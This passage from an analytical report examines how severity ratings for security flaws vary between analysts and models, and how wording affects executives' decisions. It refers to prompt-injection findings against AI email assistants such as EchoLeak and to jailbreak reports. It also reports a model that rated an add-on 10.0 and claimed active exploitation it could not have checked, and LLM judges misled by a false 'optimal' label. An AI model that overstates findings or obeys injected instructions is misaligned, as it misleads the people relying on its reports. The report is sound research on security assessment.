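The researchers first asked experienced users which CVSS questions cause disagreement. They chose three: where the attacker has to be, whether someone other than the attacker has to act, and whether the damage spreads to another system (scope). They then picked eight real flaws, mostly of very common types, and gave each participant short descriptions of four.

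### Where 196 analysts split

| Question | Flaw | Most common answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's position | Rigged PDF opened in the Chrome browser | Anywhere on the network, about 70% | 0.33 |
| Attacker's position | Rigged PDF opened in Adobe Acrobat | Local to the machine, about 60% | 0.21 |
| Attacker's position | Banking app that trusts a fake server | Anywhere on the network, about 60% | 0.75 |
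| Action by somebody else | Malicious code in a link the victim clicks | Required, 76% | 0.25 |
| Action by somebody else | Malicious code already stored in a web page | Required, 58% | 0.02 |
| Scope | Each of five flaws | Unchanged, about 60% | 0.04 to 0.08 |

The last column gives Finn's coefficient, which is about 0 when answers are no more alike than random picks and 1 when everybody agrees. For a question with two possible answers, it compares the spread of the answers with the spread of coin tosses. A 60/40 split gives 1 − (0.6 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.04, because two analysts picked at random would agree 52% of the time, compared with 50% for two coins. The banking app scores much higher despite a similar split because the coefficient treats the attacker's possible positions as points on a line, and the two popular answers (the whole network and the local network) are next to each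 other.

The scope results are the worst because participants' answers hardly varied with the flaw. About 60% chose "unchanged" for each of the five flaws, and one participant compared asking people about scope to tossing coins. CVSS's published examples imply that scope is unchanged for three of the flaws but changes for the two web-page flaws, so most participants were wrong about those two.

The stored code closely resembles the email finding. In both cases the victim does something ordinary, such as visiting a page or asking for a summary, and the analyst has to decide whether that counts as taking part. Suppose analysts split on the email finding as they did on the stored code, their answers to the two disputed questions are independent, and everybody accepts the plain reading of the other six. Then 35% would score it 6.5, 23% 7.4, 25% 7.5 and 17% 8.6. About a third would call the flaw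 medium and two thirds high, and two analysts picked at random would choose the same label only about 55% of the time.

Participants who had used CVSS for longer were no more accurate on the three questions, but those who consulted the official documents while rating were more accurate. About 30% had never read those documents. When asked what "availability" covers, 57% included access to data, which the user guide excludes. All the personal factors together explained only about 12% of the variation in accuracy, so the researchers mainly blamed the scale and its scattered documentation.

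Wunder and colleagues focused on questions likely to cause disagreement, so their figures probably overstate disagreement on an average CVSS question. Their analysts also had less information than they would have at work. But the study left out the questions that depend most on context, such as how complex the attack is and how much data it exposes, which are among the hardest to answer for the email finding.

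### The same analyst, nine months later

In autumn 2021, 59 of the participants rated flaws again. Each saw two from the original survey, mixed with two that were new to them.

| Flaw | Same severity | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code stored in a web page | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Web server that reveals its version | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Rigged PDF opened in Adobe Acrobat | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Router that lacks a cookie protection | 12 | 8 | 7 |

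The researchers highlight that 68% of these participants changed at least one of their two repeated severity ratings. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed. These figures are consistent, since if each rating had an independent 43% chance of changing, about 68% of people would change at least one of their two. The ratings rose 27 times and fell 24 times, so the participants weren't simply becoming stricter.

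The 43% is probably high for an ordinary flaw, because the researchers deliberately repeated flaws that people had disagreed about the first time. They also included two weaknesses, the server and the router, that only make some other attack easier, and analysts don't agree on whether CVSS should cover those. AI findings often have the same ambiguity, since a model that ignores its safeguards may do no damage until somebody connects it to something like a mailbox.

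When analysts disagree with each other, a finding's severity rating depends on who rates it, and when individual analysts are also inconsistent, it depends on when they rate it. Clearer rules can settle a disagreement between two analysts who each consistently apply their own reading of scope, but they may do less for an analyst whose reading changes over time. Inconsistency also limits agreement, because analysts who often contradict their own earlier ratings can't reliably match a colleague's.

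An executive who reads "6.5" or "high" sees one analyst's judgment on one day. Finding out whether another analyst would disagree, or whether the same analyst would later choose a different rating, requires a second rating made without seeing the first. A score such as 6.5 looks precise, but the median participant spent five minutes on each rating. Although 55% of participants said colleagues always or often check the scores, a reviewer who starts from an existing score does not provide an independent rating.

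The people who assign the scores know most of this. Wunder and colleagues write that 85% of participants find CVSS inconsistent, while 80% still find it useful. The 85% seems to be the share who agreed that scores differ depending on who calculates them, because only about half agreed that there is "too much inconsistency". Many analysts therefore seem to regard the variation as tolerable. Several valued CVSS as a shared way to tell customers how serious a flaw is, although the variation is hardest to see when scores are used this way.

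### EchoLeak's two scores

EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, has two official severity scores. Microsoft scored it 9.3 (critical), and the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs for the US government, scored it 7.5 (high). Each score is based on answers to eight questions. GCVE holds both sets of answers, and six of the eight are identical. Microsoft answered that the scope changed and that there was a small loss of integrity, meaning an attacker could alter something. The NVD answered no to both.

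Neither difference alone would have changed the label. Starting from the NVD's answers, a changed scope raises the score to 8.6 and a small loss of integrity raises it to 8.2, both still "high". Together they raise it to 9.3, which is "critical". Whether the scope changed depends on whether Copilot and the data it can read count as one system. Wunder and colleagues found that their participants answered this kind of question almost at random.

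Most people who look up the flaw will see only one of the scores. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, shows 9.3, while Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a security company's database, shows 7.5. Two companies that both repair critical flaws first could give this flaw different deadlines because their staff use different websites.

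CISA also changed its rating of EchoLeak's technical impact. The change history in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that the agency rated it "partial" on 11 June 2025. The agency's decision of 14 June lists it as "total". This may not be the kind of inconsistency the survey measured, because the survey's participants rated the same descriptions again, while CISA could have learned something in those three days.

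### When a model does the rating

Rating flaws at five minutes each takes a long time when AI tools find thousands of them, so developers and researchers increasingly let a model do the first rating. A model might apply the rules more consistently than people do, but the evidence so far is mixed, and most of it concerns ordinary software flaws.

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *SkillVetBench*, had models rate add-ons that give AI agents new abilities, such as controlling a desktop. For each add-on, the model answers the CVSS 4.0 questions and also scores five features of agents from 0 to 3. The second score is

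agent risk = (2 × hijackability + 1.5 × data sensitivity + 1.5 × irreversibility + 2 × reach of harm + 2 × danger in combination) / 2.7

which runs from 0 to 10. The two scores often diverge. Add-ons whose main problem is data exposure average only 1.84 on CVSS, yet the model's overall verdict on them is "suspicious". Hossain and colleagues explain that CVSS has no question about how easily text can steer an agent. One model produced both scores, so this is a difference between two sets of questions and not between two raters. The test set was labelled as malicious or harmless but not by severity, so it can't settle which score is closer to the truth.

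The newer scale also leaves room for judgement. The paper's worked example, an add-on that deletes emails on request, gets 1 for reach of harm because the damage stays within one user's mailbox, and its total is 7.2 (high). But the paper's rubric gives 0 when the harm affects only the requesting user, which would lower the total to 6.5 (medium).

Changing the model mattered more. On the same 100 labelled add-ons, the share flagged as vulnerable ranged from 35% to 95%, depending on the model. A rating can also contain claims the model could not check. One add-on got the maximum CVSS score of 10.0, with a note that attackers were already exploiting it, although the model had read only the add-on's files. All the models were open ones well behind today's best, which may agree much more closely.

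Anthropic reported much closer agreement when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to WaveSpeed, a company blog that summarised the announcement, expert contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports of software flaws. They agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them and were within one level in 98%.

The 89% agreement is less impressive if most of the reports had the same rating. If the model and the experts each rated 90% of reports "high", independently and at random, they would still agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement, corrects for this by accounting for how often each rater uses each label. Agreement also tends to be higher if the experts see the model's rating before giving their own.

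The maintainers of the software, who have to fix the flaws, agreed with Claude's ratings much less often. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at the findings in Anthropic's public ledger that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, and the maintainers 51.3%. So for at least 40% of the findings, one rated the flaw high or critical and the other rated it medium or lower, which means they gave the same rating to at most about 60%.

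The two comparisons used different findings and different judges, so they don't contradict each other. Anthropic paid its contractors to confirm and rate bugs, while a maintainer may know that nobody can reach the faulty code in practice. Garrity, who works for a company that sells vulnerability data, suspects that Claude worked from a generic prompt with little expert guidance on severity. He can't check, because the ledger doesn't include the answers behind each rating.

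The ledger keeps severity ratings from different sources separate. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines three ratings, given by Claude before any outside review, by the security firm that checks the finding and by the maintainer. If the firm later revises its rating, the finding's page shows both versions. By 2 November, Anthropic had sent 6,376 findings to outside firms, which confirmed 94.2% of them as real, according to the ledger's running totals (Anthropic, 2026). That percentage does not measure agreement on severity, because a real bug can still be trivial.

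Smaller models that companies can run on their own machines are further behind. Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning*, asked several to predict CVSS scores from short pieces of faulty code. The most reliable small model had a mean squared error of about 7, or a typical miss of about 2.6 points, which would turn a 6.5 into a 9.1 or a 3.9. The models were old and saw at most 300 characters of code, so this mainly shows that a little code isn't enough to judge severity.

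### Raters who gain from the answer

Averaging several analysts' severity ratings tends to cancel out random errors, which go in both directions, but it doesn't remove the effect of a motive that pushes the ratings one way. Ten analysts who work for a vendor may correct each other's mistakes and still share an interest in a low score.

Developers grade jailbreak reports against rubrics that the reporter usually can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to advertise how well their models withstood outside testing, so admitting to a universal jailbreak hurts their reputation. They say developers dispute the severity of findings even from Gleave's own organisation, which many developers hire. These disputes don't prove that developers are biased, since testers also have reasons to think their findings important.

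People who find flaws gain from high ratings, because bounties usually pay more for more serious flaws. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for companies, describes a pattern in which finders add a theoretical chain of further attacks to a real but minor flaw to justify a higher payment. In one case, the finder had made a server send requests on an attacker's behalf and claimed that this led to full control of the machine. HackerOne's customers are the companies that pay the bounties, so it has more reason to notice inflated reports than unfairly low ratings.

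EchoLeak doesn't fit this account well, because Microsoft, the vendor, scored the flaw higher than the government database did. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw when it published its score, so a high score may have done the company little harm. One case can't show much, but it is a reason not to assume that the higher of two ratings comes from the more honest rater.

Loosely defined questions make it easier for a scorer's motives to affect the score unnoticed. One participant in the survey by Wunder and colleagues wanted a minor weakness to be rated low, so they arbitrarily answered that the attacker needed physical access, even though nobody was paying them for a low score. A developer with something to lose could do the same with the email finding, where defensible answers give scores from 3.1 to 9.3. An outsider who saw only the score couldn't tell bias from an honest reading.

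A long run of ratings is more informative because bias pushes ratings in one direction. The changes in the follow-up survey went up about as often as down, which looks like chance. Claude's ratings, however, tend to be higher than the maintainers'. Claude could be exaggerating, or maintainers could be playing down flaws in their own software or know that software better. Once Anthropic's shorter deadlines start in January 2027, maintainers will also gain time by rating a serious flaw "medium", so the gap may widen even if the flaws stay the same.

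### Remedies and how well they are tested

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish a rubric detailed enough for an outside expert to tell whether a jailbreak counts as high severity. CVSS is an indirect test of this idea, since its rules have been public for years and its users still split 60/40 on scope. The survey participants who opened the documents while rating were more accurate, but that may be because careful people are more likely to open them. Even if a public rubric did little for consistency, it would let a researcher dispute a particular answer instead of only the final grade.

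They also propose an appeal to an independent expert. To override the expert, a developer would need its leadership's approval and would have to include the decision in published totals, so that readers could see if it habitually graded findings too low. This addresses the motive for low grades more directly than a rubric does, but they don't cite a trial of it. Because an appeal replaces one person's rating with another's, the expert would need to be more consistent than the analysts in the survey, as well as more neutral.

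Using several raters reduces random error, but only modestly. In the email example, where about 65% of analysts would say "high", a majority vote of three would say "high" about 72% of the time. Two such panels would agree about 60% of the time, compared with 55% for two single analysts. Hossain and colleagues recommend combining several models, also to reduce random error. Participants in the CVSS survey reported that about ten people on average take part in a rating at their workplaces, but the survey tested participants individually, so it can't show whether teams do better.

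Publishing the separate ratings may be more useful than merging them. Anthropic's ledger already lists them separately, which let Garrity find within months the gap between Claude's ratings and the maintainers' that a single agreed rating would have hidden.

An analyst could also give a range of scores. Wunder and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in each rating but didn't ask for a range, so their survey can't show whether analysts would choose sensible ones. Including every defensible answer would give the email finding a range of 3.1 to 9.3, which is too wide to be useful. Varying only the two answers that analysts are most likely to dispute gives 6.5 to 8.6. The analyst could then tell the CISO that the flaw is medium or high, depending on whether asking for a summary counts as taking part in the attack and whether the assistant and the mailbox are one system. The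 engineers can settle the second question in an afternoon.

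## Experiments on wording and decisions

After the analyst explains why the email finding is medium or high, the CISO still has to word it for the executive. The best-known evidence that such wording can change a decision comes from an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. They asked people to imagine a disease outbreak that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. Half the participants read the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, and the other half read them described as deaths.

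| Version | Sure option | Uncertain option |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | One-third chance of saving all 600, two-thirds chance of saving nobody (28%) |
| Deaths | 400 people will die (22%) | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 die (78%) |

The two sure options are the same programme, since 200 survivors out of 600 means 400 deaths. The two uncertain options are also the same. Yet most people preferred the sure programme in one version and the gamble in the other.

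Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory explains the switch. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a starting point, and the wording sets that point, which is everybody dead in one version and everybody alive in the other. Each further life saved or lost also matters a little less to them than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the felt value of an outcome is the square root of the number of lives, with a minus sign for deaths. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth √200, or about 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of √600, or about 8.2, so people prefer the sure option. In the other version, 400 certain deaths are worth −20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is worth about −16.3, so people prefer the gamble.

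### Security budgets described as savings or losses

Beebe, Young and Chang (2013), in *Framing Information Security Budget Requests to Maximize Investments*, rewrote the disease problem for people who set or influence security budgets. In the scenario, a company that doesn't invest in security can expect to lose $600,000 worth of assets. One group chose between a security programme that would save $200,000 for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving everything and a two-thirds chance of saving nothing. A second group saw the same programmes described as a certain loss of $400,000 and a two-thirds chance of losing all $600,000.

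Of the 20 people who read about savings, 14 (70%) chose the sure programme, compared with 4 of the 24 (17%) who read about losses. The gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but with 44 people its size is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28 to 78 percentage points.

Beebe and colleagues invited roughly 600 people, mainly through two security groups. Of the 44 participants, the 31 who described their backgrounds had worked in information security for 18 years on average, and more than half of them were directors or top executives. They were therefore more expert in security than the executive in the email example.

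A much larger test found a much smaller effect. In *Sometimes You Just Gotta Risk It for the Biscuit*, Leinonen and Denny (2024) asked 853 students on a programming course in New Zealand to imagine that a project was going to be six days late and would lose 10% of the marks per day. They could recover two days for certain or take a one-third chance of recovering all six. Half of those who saw the options worded as days recovered took the gamble (190 of 381), compared with 61% of those who saw them worded as days of delay (290 of 472). The gap was about 12 points, roughly a fifth of the gap in the security study. The study partly repeated work by Graf-Vlachy, whose 124 participants, all professional software engineers, also took more risks when the options were worded as delay.

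In the student version, both wordings gave the date on which the student would hand in the project, so anyone could see that recovering two days and finishing four days late were the same outcome. Beebe and colleagues told one group that $200,000 would be saved and left them to work out that the other $400,000 would be lost. A reader could reasonably take that to mean "at least $200,000". The dates may have shrunk the effect, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to tell. A CISO still loses little by stating the whole outcome.

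Beebe and colleagues advise security staff to talk about the assets a budget will protect rather than what the company will lose without it. They reason that people who read about losses take more risks and will therefore invest less. They suggest that this may partly explain why nearly a third of security practitioners think their organisations underfund security.

The experiment didn't test the second step. Both options were security programmes, neither had a price, and participants couldn't choose not to invest. Those who took the gamble supported security as much as those who took the sure thing, but accepted a wider range of possible results.

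Whether loss wording would shrink a real budget depends on which choice looks certain. At the email company, the delay is certain and the launch is the gamble, so loss wording might favour the launch. Suppose instead that a shop loses a steady $50,000 a month to card fraud and is considering a detection system that may not work. Carrying on without the system is the sure loss and buying it is the gamble, so the same theory predicts that loss wording would make the shop more likely to buy it.

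### One sentence in a proposal

*Executives' Commitment to Information Security* (Menon and Siponen, 2020) tested something closer to a budget decision. In 2012, Menon and Siponen mailed short security proposals to executives at the 690 largest companies in Finland, and 132 replied. Sixty-nine were presidents, chairs or chief executives, and none was a security officer. Each read five proposals, which produced 655 usable responses.

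Each proposal gave the risk of a breach (low, medium or high), the business value the company would lose in one (low, medium or high) and the cost of the solution as a percentage of that loss. It ended by stating either that investing would make the company less vulnerable (the positive version) or that not investing would make it more vulnerable (the negative version). The researchers varied all four parts at random. Executives then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to commit to the request.

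| What varied | Average commitment | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the solution | 5.56 at 15% of the loss, 4.24 at 95% | 1.32 |
| Risk of a breach | 5.36 when high, 4.23 when low | 1.13 |
| Potential loss | 5.35 when high, 4.30 when low | 1.05 |
| Sentence on vulnerability | 4.86 when positive, 4.83 when negative | 0.03 |

The estimated overall effect of the wording was 0.03 points, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so any overall effect was small compared with the effects of cost, risk and loss.

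The executives saw the risk of a breach described in a word, never as a probability. Changing that word from "medium" to "high" raised their average commitment from 4.92 to 5.36, an increase about 15 times the difference between the protection and exposure wordings. The risk of a breach isn't the same as the severity of a flaw. But if executives treat the two labels alike, the analyst's choice between "medium" and "high" will matter far more than whether the CISO writes about protection or exposure, and two analysts would often choose different ratings for the same flaw.

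Menon and Siponen found that as the solution became more expensive, commitment fell faster with the negative sentence than with the positive one. They estimate that raising the cost from 15% to 95% of the loss lowers commitment by about 1.6 points with the positive sentence and 2.1 points with the negative one.

The effect of the wording also depended on how executives like their staff to persuade them. The questionnaire asked whether they wanted facts and evidence of a financial return, or an exciting vision of what a project could achieve. The more an executive valued the vision, the better the negative sentence worked compared with the positive one. A preference for facts made no difference to how an executive responded to the sentence.

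The results for both combinations could easily be due to chance. Each estimate is only about twice its standard error, and the researchers tested five combinations. If the wording had no effect, a result as strong as the one for cost would occur about one time in 20. The paper's text gives this probability as less than one in 1,000 for the vision result, but the estimate (0.171) and standard error (0.08) imply about one in 30.

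The researchers also warn security managers not to use negative wording with executives who like an inspiring vision. They calculate that a 10-point rise in cost lowers commitment by 0.27 under the negative sentence, more than the 0.17 that the sentence gains with these executives. But the wording accounts for only about 0.07 of that drop. The rest is the ordinary effect of a higher price, which would also occur with the positive sentence. The more defensible advice is that a positive sentence may help an expensive proposal. That gives Beebe and colleagues some support, but only for such proposals.

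### A diagram that made people more confident

Yildiz and Böhme, in *Effects of information security risk visualization on managerial decision making*, kept the wording the same and varied whether participants saw a diagram. Participants read about an invented online shop that expected two attacks a year, each flooding its website with traffic so that customers couldn't use it. The attacks would cost about $800,000 in total. Participants could choose an expensive product that left little risk, a cheaper one that left more, or neither. Forty-four people read only the text, and another 41 also saw a diagram of the shop's systems, their weak points and the possible defences.

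People who saw the diagram were more confident in their choice, scoring 11.2 against 10.0 on a scale from 3 to 15. They also rated the risk higher, at 11.6 against 10.8 on a similar scale. But their choices were no more cautious, and they understood the case no better. Both groups averaged just under four correct answers to five questions about the case, although two thirds of those who saw the diagram said it had helped them understand.

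Yildiz and Böhme warn that a visual aid may do harm if it makes people more confident in a wrong decision. For example, a red, amber and green chart of twelve AI security issues might make an executive more confident in the launch date without showing that a stranger can still get the assistant to forward a contract.

The researchers' scoring method weakens the finding that choices didn't change. Buying the cheaper, riskier product earned two points for risk-taking, buying the expensive one earned one, and buying neither earned none, so someone who bought no protection counted as more cautious than someone who bought the expensive product. If the diagram had persuaded some people to buy the expensive product instead of nothing, their scores would have gone up, which could have hidden a move towards caution among other participants.

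Participants also had trouble with negatives. To catch people who gave every statement the same answer, the researchers reversed some of the statements, including one that said the impact of an attack on part of the business "would not be serious". Most respondents seem to have missed the reversal, and the researchers dropped those statements from the risk scale. An executive with twelve issues to read may also miss the negative in a phrase such as "exploitation cannot be ruled out". Some participants may not have been reading the statements, which would be a bigger problem for the study. The participants weren't typical executives either. They came from security mailing lists and social media, and nearly half were in their twenties.

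### Why the results differ

The experiments changed different things and asked for different decisions.

| Experiment | What changed between versions | What participants decided | Could they choose to spend nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beebe and colleagues | A sure result and a gamble, described as savings or as losses | Which of two security programmes to prefer | No |
| Menon and Siponen | One sentence, on the benefit of investing or the harm of not investing | How strongly to back one proposal | Yes, by rejecting it |
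| Yildiz and Böhme | A diagram added to the same text | Which of two products to buy | Yes |

Beebe and colleagues tested risky-choice framing and gave both programmes the same average result, so participants had little basis for choosing other than their attitude to risk. Menon and Siponen tested goal framing and presented the framed sentence alongside facts that gave executives good reasons to accept or refuse. Yildiz and Böhme gave one group extra material, so they didn't test framing in the strict sense.

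Wording probably matters most when a decision is otherwise close. Launch decisions usually resemble the Finnish proposals more than the disease problem, since one option is slower, more expensive or safer than the other. So a CISO's phrasing is unlikely to overturn a strong case, but it could decide a close one. The choice between a two-week delay and a filter that stops 48 of 50 attempts may well be close.

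The probability of the loss matters too. Mersinas, Hartig and colleagues (2016) asked 78 people, most of them working security professionals, how much they would pay to reduce or remove various risks in *Measuring Attitude towards Risk Treatment Actions amongst Information Security Professionals*. One set of questions involved an asset worth $75,000.

| Chance of losing the $75,000 | Expected loss | Average price participants would pay to remove the risk |
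|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3,750 | About $12,100 |
| 15% | $11,250 | About $16,100 |
| 50% | $37,500 | About $25,700 |

All these questions were about losses, yet participants were willing to pay about three times the expected loss to remove a 5% risk. They offered less than the expected loss, in effect accepting a gamble, only when the risk was 50%. Prospect theory predicts this pattern, because people tend to give small probabilities too much weight.

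The gamble in Beebe and colleagues' scenario had a two-thirds chance of losing everything, but most of the breaches that a security budget guards against are much less likely. A CISO who describes a 5% chance of a serious theft in terms of losses may therefore make an executive more cautious, not less cautious as Beebe and colleagues' advice assumes.

Mersinas and colleagues also tested wording directly, using small sums of money. They randomly assigned participants to three groups: 25 people started with $30 and could lose some of it, 28 started with nothing and could win money, and 25 received a fresh $10 before each set of decisions and could lose that. Wording affected how much people would pay to remove a risk completely, and those who read about winnings offered the most. It made no clear difference to how much they would pay to halve the probability or size of a loss. Most security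 measures, including both of the email company's remedies, only reduce a risk.

People who received a separate $10 each time also offered more to remove a risk than those who started with $30. A company that gives each project its own security budget might therefore see more cautious choices than one with a single shared budget. Gift certificates of a few dollars are weak evidence about corporate budgets, but the participants' payment did depend on one of their choices, and they didn't know in advance which one. The stakes in the other three teams' security experiments were entirely hypothetical.

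When the risk of losing the asset was 5%, participants would pay an average of about $7,800 to halve that risk, but about $10,500 to halve the amount they could lose. Both reduce the expected loss by $1,875. Participants also preferred to limit the size of the loss when the risk was 15%, but not when it was 50% or in abstract gambles with no security story. If executives share this preference, they might approve a limit on how many files the assistant can send in a day more readily than a better filter, even if both reduced the expected loss equally.

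### Experience as a safeguard

The evidence doesn't show that senior people are immune to such effects. The Finnish executives showed no overall effect of wording, but the experienced budget-setters in the study by Beebe and colleagues showed a very large one. Mersinas (2016) compared security professionals with university students in his doctoral thesis, *Risk Perception and Attitude in Information Security Decision-making*. The two groups' preferences differed measurably, but in both groups, what people would pay to avoid a risk didn't always match what they picked when they had to choose between risks. An executive's apparent appetite for risk may therefore depend partly on whether the CISO asks how much they would spend or which option they would prefer.

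*Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development* (Jalali, 2017) tested the effect of experience on security decisions but did not vary the wording. In a computer game, 38 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience in IT or security and 29 master's students with none divided a company's resources among preventing, detecting and recovering from attacks. Over 1,479 simulated runs of five years each, the professionals' best results were no better than the students'. The game rewarded investing before the first attack, and the professionals were no quicker to see this.

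Jalali also reports that professionals learned from repeated play, because those who completed more runs achieved higher best scores. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the best of 12 attempts will tend to beat the best of six even if the player learns nothing, just as the best of 392 jailbreak attempts will tend to beat a single attempt. The students' correlations were also slightly higher than the professionals', although Jalali found only the professionals' statistically significant.

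### Numbers or words

An executive could misread "mitigation in place" much as President Kennedy misread an assessment of the plan for what became the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed among themselves in 1961 that the plan had about a 30% probability of success, but told Kennedy in writing only that it had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, said they thought readers would take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant that the odds were favourable. Nobody can know whether "30%" would have changed his decision, but it would have been much harder to misread.

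*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Decision-makers who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. People who prefer vague words often argue that a precise figure could bias the analyst who produces it or the official who reads it, but these results are the opposite of what one would expect if numbers made officials reckless.

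In the experiments, putting probabilities in numbers also made participants more overconfident when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, especially those who were worst at estimating. Friedman and colleagues think that training may correct this. A later study of 1,894 national security officials, *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), supports them. Two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' performance at judging uncertainty.

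For the email assistant, these results favour giving the executive the numbers. If the executive responds as the officials did, "the attack still worked in 2 of 50 attempts" should make the executive less keen to launch and more likely to ask what else the engineers tried. The answer would reveal that the engineers had tested the filter against only one message. But the company should be more careful about asking the CISO for the probability that criminals will exploit the flaw in the first month. That probability would be a guess rather than a count like 2 in 50, and the CISO might trust it too much once it was written as a percentage.

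The participants in Friedman and colleagues' study were officials weighing military or diplomatic action, not software executives, and they read expert estimates rather than test results. The result supports using numbers, but it doesn't justify leaving out what the numbers measure.

Organisations that have to describe risk in words can choose them by testing what readers think they mean. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built vocabularies for probability by asking people what each term meant to them. Readers understood these better than the official vocabularies of the UN's climate panel, the US National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence. A security team could do something similar in an afternoon by asking its own executives what they think "high severity" or "mitigated" implies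 about the chance of a theft. Some of the answers would probably differ from what the CISO expects.

### When the reader is a model

Models now rate many findings before any person does, so wording could also affect decisions through the models' ratings. In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to grade plans for defending against attacks such as ransomware, from 1 ("very bad") to 6 ("excellent"). For each of 27 combinations of attack and budget, the researchers used an optimisation program to find the best plan and built a deliberately poor one for comparison.

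With neutral names, the best plans averaged 4.82 and the poor ones 1.76, so the models could tell them apart. Renaming the poor plan "optimal defender", with no other changes, raised its average to 3.44. Calling the best plan poor lowered its score by only 0.44.

The instructions to the judges also mattered. In the main version, judges assessed how far each plan reduced the risk along the attacker's best route. In another, they assessed strengths and weaknesses more generally, and in a third they did the same but with a numerical score.

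| Instructions to the model | Poor plan labelled "optimal" | Best plan with a neutral name | How often the mislabelled plan scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge risk reduction, grade in words | 3.44 | 4.82 | 26% |
| Judge strengths and weaknesses, grade in words | 4.40 | 4.59 | 43% |
| Judge strengths and weaknesses, grade in numbers | 5.30 | 4.74 | 71% |

Under the third set of instructions, the mislabelled plan beat the best one most of the time. The numbers may not have caused this, because the researchers also stopped requiring the judges to spread their grades over a wide range.

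Malacaria and Zhang call these framing effects, but they differ from the disease problem. "Optimal" is a false claim about the plan, and "judge risk reduction" is a different question from "judge strengths and weaknesses". A person who trusted the label would have been misinformed rather than inconsistent. The models were wrong to rely on the label because they had enough information to check it. People might do the same, but no people graded the plans, so the study can't show whether executives are more or less gullible than the models. All four companies have since released newer models.

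Malacaria and Zhang recommend hiding names and avoiding suggestive labels when a model evaluates security plans. For the email finding, that would mean deleting "high severity" and "mitigation in place" from the report before asking a model to rate it, just as a second analyst should rate a flaw without seeing the first score.

### The test that is missing

None of these experiments used a finding from AI red teaming, and we found no experiment in which executives or officials read such a finding and decided what to do about it. The security experiments also didn't test attribute framing, which means describing the same result in positive or negative terms, such as "ignored the hidden instruction in 48 of 50 attempts" or "obeyed it in 2 of 50". This is probably the wording choice a CISO faces most often.

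There are two reasons to expect a larger effect for AI findings. Most executives know roughly what a $400,000 loss means for their company, but few know whether 2 successes in 50 is good or bad, so they may rely more on the tone of the sentence. Beebe and colleagues also told participants to treat the estimates as exact, whereas nobody knows how often a reworded message would succeed with the email assistant, so the CISO has more room to sound worried or relaxed.

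Other differences could shrink the effect. An executive in a launch meeting can ask what "mitigation" means, and a colleague who wants the launch delayed can restate the same facts the other way round. Menon and Siponen acknowledge that they studied one executive per company and didn't observe how a group decides. An executive might also ignore the details and ask the CISO for a recommendation, and then the wording would hardly matter.

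A direct test would be simple to design. Researchers could give people who approve software launches a one-page account of the email finding, with the filter ready and the confirmation step five weeks away. They would randomly vary whether the page says "ignored in 48 of 50" or "obeyed in 2 of 50", and whether it mentions the single test message. Participants would choose to launch with the filter, wait for the confirmation step or ask for more testing, then say whether an outsider could still steal a file. Comparing their answers to that last question would show whether a wording improved their understanding or only changed their choice.

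Recruiting enough participants is difficult. If the wording shifted decisions by 12 percentage points, as it did with the students, a study would need about 265 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A study of 44 people can reliably detect only a shift of about 40 points. Getting 530 responses would require writing to about 2,800 companies at Menon and Siponen's response rate, and sending more than 7,000 invitations at Beebe and colleagues' rate. Showing each executive several findings, as Menon and Siponen did, would reduce the number of participants needed, although people who see both wordings may notice what the researchers are testing.

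Companies that report thousands of flaws to software maintainers could also test wording without recruiting anyone, by randomly varying the summaries and comparing how quickly maintainers release a fix. This would measure decisions with real consequences, though by people who can read the code and not by executives. Some maintainers would receive the less effective summary and might fix a dangerous flaw later as a result, so a company could justify the test only if it did not know beforehand which version was better.

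## What boards and security chiefs say about reporting

In a large company, several people handle a finding before anyone makes a decision. The experiments couldn't follow that process, but researchers have asked some of those people what happens to the finding along the way.

Opdenbusch, Hielscher and Sasse (2025), in *Where Are We On Cyber?*, spoke to leaders of large British companies about how security information reaches the board. Lowry, Vance and Vance, in *Inexpert Supervision*, compared directors with and without a security background. Barre, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty Shades of Orange*, asked security chiefs how boards react to colour ratings. IANS, which advises security chiefs, published a benchmark survey in 2026 with Artico Search, which recruits them, and The CAP Group, which advises directors. IANS announced the survey in *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO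 Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026).

| Study | Who answered | How the researchers found them | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
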